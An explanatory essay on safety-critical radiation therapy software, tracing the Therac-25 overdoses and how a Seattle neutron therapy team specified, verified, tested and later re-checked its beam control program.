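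A program still needs a good specification even when proving it correct takes less work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions are now the bottleneck. Anthropic could apply the same basic requirement, that the code not crash, to all 123 libraries because hardly any program should crash. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data-compression program, follows its published standard, which engineers had written decades earlier. The tolerance for a leaf in a neutron beam has to come from people who know the machine and the treatment, because no general rule or published standard can supply it.

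## How did Jacky's team make the neutron therapy software safe?

Jacky's team finished the first part of the requirements for its new control program in December 1990. By then most people who worked with radiation machines knew about the Therac-25, which Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had built to treat cancer with electrons or x-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

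### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 used one electron beam for both electron and x-ray treatment. For electron treatment, magnets shaped the beam. For x-rays, the beam struck a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each. According to *Turntable Positioning*, x-ray mode needed about 100 times as much beam current, because the metal cone that evened out the x-rays also absorbed most of them. If the turntable was in the wrong position, nothing weakened the beam before it reached the patient.

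The Daily WTF's *The Therac-25 Incident* describes how this happened in Texas on 21 March 1986. A technician typed X for x-ray instead of E for electron, then moved the cursor back to correct it. She typed so fast that the screen changed but the program did not recalculate the beam settings. The machine then produced an x-ray-strength beam with the turntable set for electrons. The console showed "Malfunction 54" and reported an underdose, so she told it to continue. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads (units of absorbed radiation), but the patient received between 16,000 and 25,000. The hospital's physicist later had to practise typing quickly enough to reproduce the fault.

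A different error caused the January 1987 accident at Yakima, in Jacky's own state. The program checked the turntable only when a one-byte counter was not zero. The counter could hold only the numbers 0 to 255, and adding 1 to 255 brought it back to 0, so the program skipped the check once in every 256 increments. If the operator started the beam at that moment, it came on at full strength whatever the position of the turntable.

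The older Therac-20 had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, so a software error could hurt someone only if the hardware also failed to stop it. AECL removed most of these protections from the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, some of it from earlier machines, according to *Medical Radiation* in SEBoK, a systems engineering reference. AECL left remaining programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25, reasoning that testing and years of use had reduced them. A single programmer had written the software with very little documentation, according to *Therac-25 software development and design*. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* recounts that the US Food and Drug Administration eventually concluded that nobody could rely on software alone to keep the machine safe.

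Jacky read about the Texas overdoses in *The New York Times* on 21 June 1986 and posted about them the same day in RISKS Digest's *RISKS-3.11* (1986), calling the news a "VERY SCARY STORY". A typical patient received 4,000 to 6,000 rads over a month or more, from machines that delivered roughly 100 rads a minute. At that rate, 17,000 rads would take almost three hours. At first, Jacky thought no machine could physically deliver such a dose in seconds.

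Jacky guessed that the machine had raised the beam current before the metal target was in place. He was right that an x-ray-strength beam had reached the patient without a target in the way, but wrong about the cause, which was that the machine had not registered a correction. He also suspected that an interlock between current and target had broken, but AECL had relied on software for that protection. Jacky stressed that he was speculating without knowing the machine's design. In the same online discussion, Parnas pointed out that the program had accepted an unsafe combination of settings and mishandled fast typing.

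Jacky returned to the subject in a 1989 essay, "Programmed for Disaster", and in 1991. A later essay in RISKS Digest cites the 1991 piece as evidence that laboratory testing is not enough to make a product reliable.

### One rule for the beam

Jacky and colleagues thought accidents like these began with poor decisions, or no decision at all, about which jobs to give to computers, to hardware and to people. They started their own design with the rule that the beam could turn on, or stay on, only while the machine's actual setup matched a stored prescription that the operator had selected and approved.

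The program continually compared the machine's settings with the prescribed ones and kept the beam off if they differed. The console had a lamp for each of six subsystems, green when it was ready and red when it was not. An operator could deliberately override a red condition, which turned the lamp yellow, so the settings did not always have to match. A similar comparison on the Therac-25 would have stopped the Texas treatment, as long as it used the actual beam current and not the program's out-of-date value.

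The team wrote software only for work that involved a lot of data, such as checking 40 leaf positions, because good control software takes so much effort to write. They used wiring wherever it could do the job, including for the beam-on and beam-off buttons and many of the safety functions.

They also assumed that the computers would sometimes fail. Starting the beam took at least two computers, but each could put the equipment it controlled into a safe state on its own. The control computer, for instance, sent the prescribed dose to a separate dose controller and signaled it to close the relays that allowed the beam. The dose controller opened the relays once the patient had received the dose, or if it detected an error. If the control program crashed during treatment, the beam would still stop at the right time. Electromechanical counters kept a record of the dose even if the building lost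 power.

The team also separated control from data handling. Programs on ordinary desktop computers prepared the prescriptions and analysed the treatment records, while the control program ran on its own small computer and did only what was necessary to treat the patient. It could read the prescription file but never change it. If it found the file damaged, it kept using the copy already in its memory. This kept the program small enough for the team to study closely. It used only 31 of its operating system's more than 1,400 functions.

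The therapist still had final responsibility. Software could check a leaf's position but not whether the right person was lying on the couch. Before pressing the button, the therapist identified the patient, chose the field, compared it with the paper chart, positioned the patient and guided any large moving parts that might hit someone. The therapist also kept a paper record of every dose to check the computer's record.

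Jacky's team designed the console around this work. It had no mouse or overlapping windows because they wanted the therapist to watch the patient instead of the screen. A therapist needed only three of the console's 20 screens for an ordinary treatment.

### From specification to working program

Partway through the project, Jacky and Patrick reported in *Modelling, Checking and Implementing a Control Program for a Radiation Therapy Machine* that they had about 1,200 lines of formal specification in Z and 6,000 lines of code. The specification eventually came to 2,103 lines, with 410 state variables and 105 transitions between states, and the finished program had 15,786 lines of C. The interlocking logic accounted for only 474 lines of the program, about 3%. Graphics took up about a third of the code, and the team wrote no Z for that part.

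Jacky's team did most of the safety analysis by eye. They read through the transitions, looking for any that could break an invariant, and worked out a few cases with pencil and paper. Jacky and his colleagues admitted that this method was fallible and depended on judgment about where to look hardest.

The team used software tools for narrower checks. One caught mistakes in the notation, and a theorem prover looked for formulas that made no sense for some values, such as one that referred to the 41st of 40 leaves. The team also wrote a much simplified version of the program for a model checker, a tool that tries every possible sequence of events. It could find faults that appeared only when two tasks ran in a particular order. The fast-typing error in the Therac-25 was also a timing fault, and ordinary testing had missed it.

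These methods could find mistakes in the design but not in the C code. The team formally verified just one page of code, by hand. They checked the rest by reading it against the specification and testing it.

Testing was awkward because the hospital was still treating patients with the machine under its old control system, so the team built one version of the program that ran on a desktop computer and another that ran on the real control computer with simulated equipment. Scripts fed in keystrokes and sensor readings so the team could repeat the same tests after every change. Once they had access to the machine itself, testers worked at the console from a written plan. They reset computers in the middle of treatments and replaced relays with jumper wires to imitate breakdowns.

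The number of errors fell at each stage:

| Stage | Began | Fields run | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop version | October 1996 | – | 126 |
| Simulated equipment | January 1998 | – | 57 |
| Evaluation on the machine | February 1998 | 582 | 27 |
| Acceptance test | April 1999 | 403 | 8 |
| First months of treatment | July 1999 | 2,015 | 6 |
| Routine treatment, to April 2001 | November 1999 | 7,165 | 4 |

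### The first two years

By May 2001, the new system had delivered more than 9,000 fields. Jacky and colleagues reported that it had never delivered an incorrect treatment and that they had never had to postpone a treatment for technical reasons.

This is a good record, but it cannot rule out rare failures. A common rule of thumb is that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For the 9,180 fields in the table, that limit is about one in 3,060. AECL had also trusted its software because of its long use. The Seattle team had better reasons for confidence, because they had a written account of which states were safe and hardware that could stop the beam without the software.

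Therapists and physicists found ten errors during those two years, or about 0.6 per thousand lines of code. The team's earlier treatment planning program had gone into use with 2.1 per thousand, and a 1984 textbook they cite gives one to ten as typical for commercial software. Jacky and colleagues credited formal methods, and possibly automated testing, for the improvement.

Formal methods may well have helped, but comparing these two programs cannot show how much. The team had written detailed requirements for the planning program and tested it thoroughly, but without automated scripts or a formal specification, so they introduced both at once in the second program. The programs also did different jobs, and the programmers had several more years of experience when they wrote the second.

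The worst of the errors sometimes caused the program to record the wrong number of treatments or the wrong total dose for a field. The beam had worked correctly, but staff who trusted a wrong total could have given a patient too many or too few treatments. Therapists noticed on the first day that the figures disagreed.

The program also crashed 15 times, three of them during power or network disturbances. The other twelve crashes came at the end of a run, shortly after the beam had turned off, and happened about once every 770 fields. The team suspected a programming error but never found one. The crashes put nobody in danger, and treatment resumed once staff restarted the program. The figure of 0.6 is based only on the ten errors that the team found and corrected, so it leaves out whatever caused these crashes. Jacky and colleagues called the program "nearly error free" because nobody had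 discovered a new error in eight months. That description seems too generous, since a recurring crash was still unexplained.

The control computers at first shared the hospital's network, where a faulty device caused delays, a crash and a damaged file. The team moved the computers to a private network, and the problems stopped.

### Moving to EPICS

The C program remained in use until July 2015, according to *Investigating safety of a radiotherapy machine using system models with pluggable checkers* (2016), by Pernsteiner, Loncaric and colleagues, including Jacky. Its replacement used EPICS, the accelerator toolkit. In his 2013 talk, Jacky said EPICS suited the machine well and made development faster than C alone.

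But EPICS was much larger and more complicated than anything the team had allowed into the C version. The staff could not fully audit its code, according to *Toward a Dependability Case Language and Workflow for a Radiation Therapy System*, a 2015 research plan that Jacky wrote with Ernst, Grossman and colleagues. EPICS sometimes behaved in ways the staff could not explain, so they used only 19 of its constructs.

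The hardware made this less risky. Jacky explained that two independent circuits compared the accumulating dose with the prescribed dose, and either could turn off the beam. A timer would also stop it if the treatment ran too long. None of these needed EPICS to be running.

The circuits still needed the correct value for the prescribed dose, which travelled from the planning system through several programs, including EPICS. If one of those programs changed 100 to 1,000, the circuits would let the beam run until it had delivered 1,000. Ernst and colleagues therefore treated the software as safety-critical, even though it could never prevent the beam from being switched off by other means.

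### Checking the new version

In 2001 people had checked the beam rule mostly by reading. Pernsteiner and colleagues turned it into one property that a computer could check. During treatment, the beam must turn off if any physical setting moves outside its prescribed tolerance, unless the operator has overridden that setting. Operators need the override because a faulty sensor can raise a false alarm.

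Keeping this promise takes a chain of equipment. If the treatment couch turns too far, for example:

1. A sensor reading reaches the control software over the network.
2. The software compares the reading with the prescription and signals an industrial controller.
3. The controller cuts the current to a coil.
4. A hard-wired relay opens, the cyclotron loses power and the beam stops.

The researchers described the whole chain in Alloy, a specification language that resembles Z but has an automatic checker. Their argument has the form *S* ⇒ *P*, where *S* is the description of the system and *P* is the safety property. The checker searches for a sequence of events in which *S* is true and *P* is false. If it finds one, either the machine is unsafe or the description is incomplete.

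The argument also depends on evidence that each part behaves as described. For the control software, the team wrote a verifier that could prove that an out-of-tolerance reading always triggered the shutdown signal. Other tools checked the industrial controller and its connection to the software. The project took only 2,700 lines of code, and a complete check ran in less than an hour.

It found serious mistakes. One concerned the gantry, the arm that rotates the beam around the patient. The program should have treated 0° and 360° as the same angle, since they are the same position. Because of an arithmetic error, it treated any two angles equally far from 180° as the same. A gantry at 200° would have satisfied a prescription for 160°, and the beam could have entered the patient from the wrong direction. A tester who tried only 0° and 360° would have seen the correct answer, which is the problem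 with testing that Parnas had described.

The hospital's engineers had already found the gantry error, early in the new program's first production run. They told the researchers only that a bug involved the gantry angle, and the verifier then produced an example of it. The verifier also exposed a second problem that nobody had noticed. According to the EPICS manual, a certain operation included the last item in a range, but the installed version left it out. The hospital's program worked correctly only because of this bug. If the engineers had upgraded to a corrected version of EPICS, the beam might have failed to turn off when a setting was wrong.

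A simpler tool found 59 references to records that did not exist in the program. Most pointed to records on another computer, but three contained a misspelled name that would have stopped operators from seeing certain error messages.

The check covers only one safety property and sequences of up to ten events, which is enough for every treatment scenario the team knew about. It cannot detect a wrong prescription. It also assumes that the network never loses a message, which the researchers had forgotten to state until the checker produced a case in which a lost message left the beam on. Jacky and colleagues had written in 2001 that the safety of the earlier system never depended on a message arriving. The later model may have left out safeguards that would detect a missing message, but its proof still depends on the network delivering every message. The evidence that the network and the hard-wired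 interlocks are reliable is the written judgment of an expert who inspected them.
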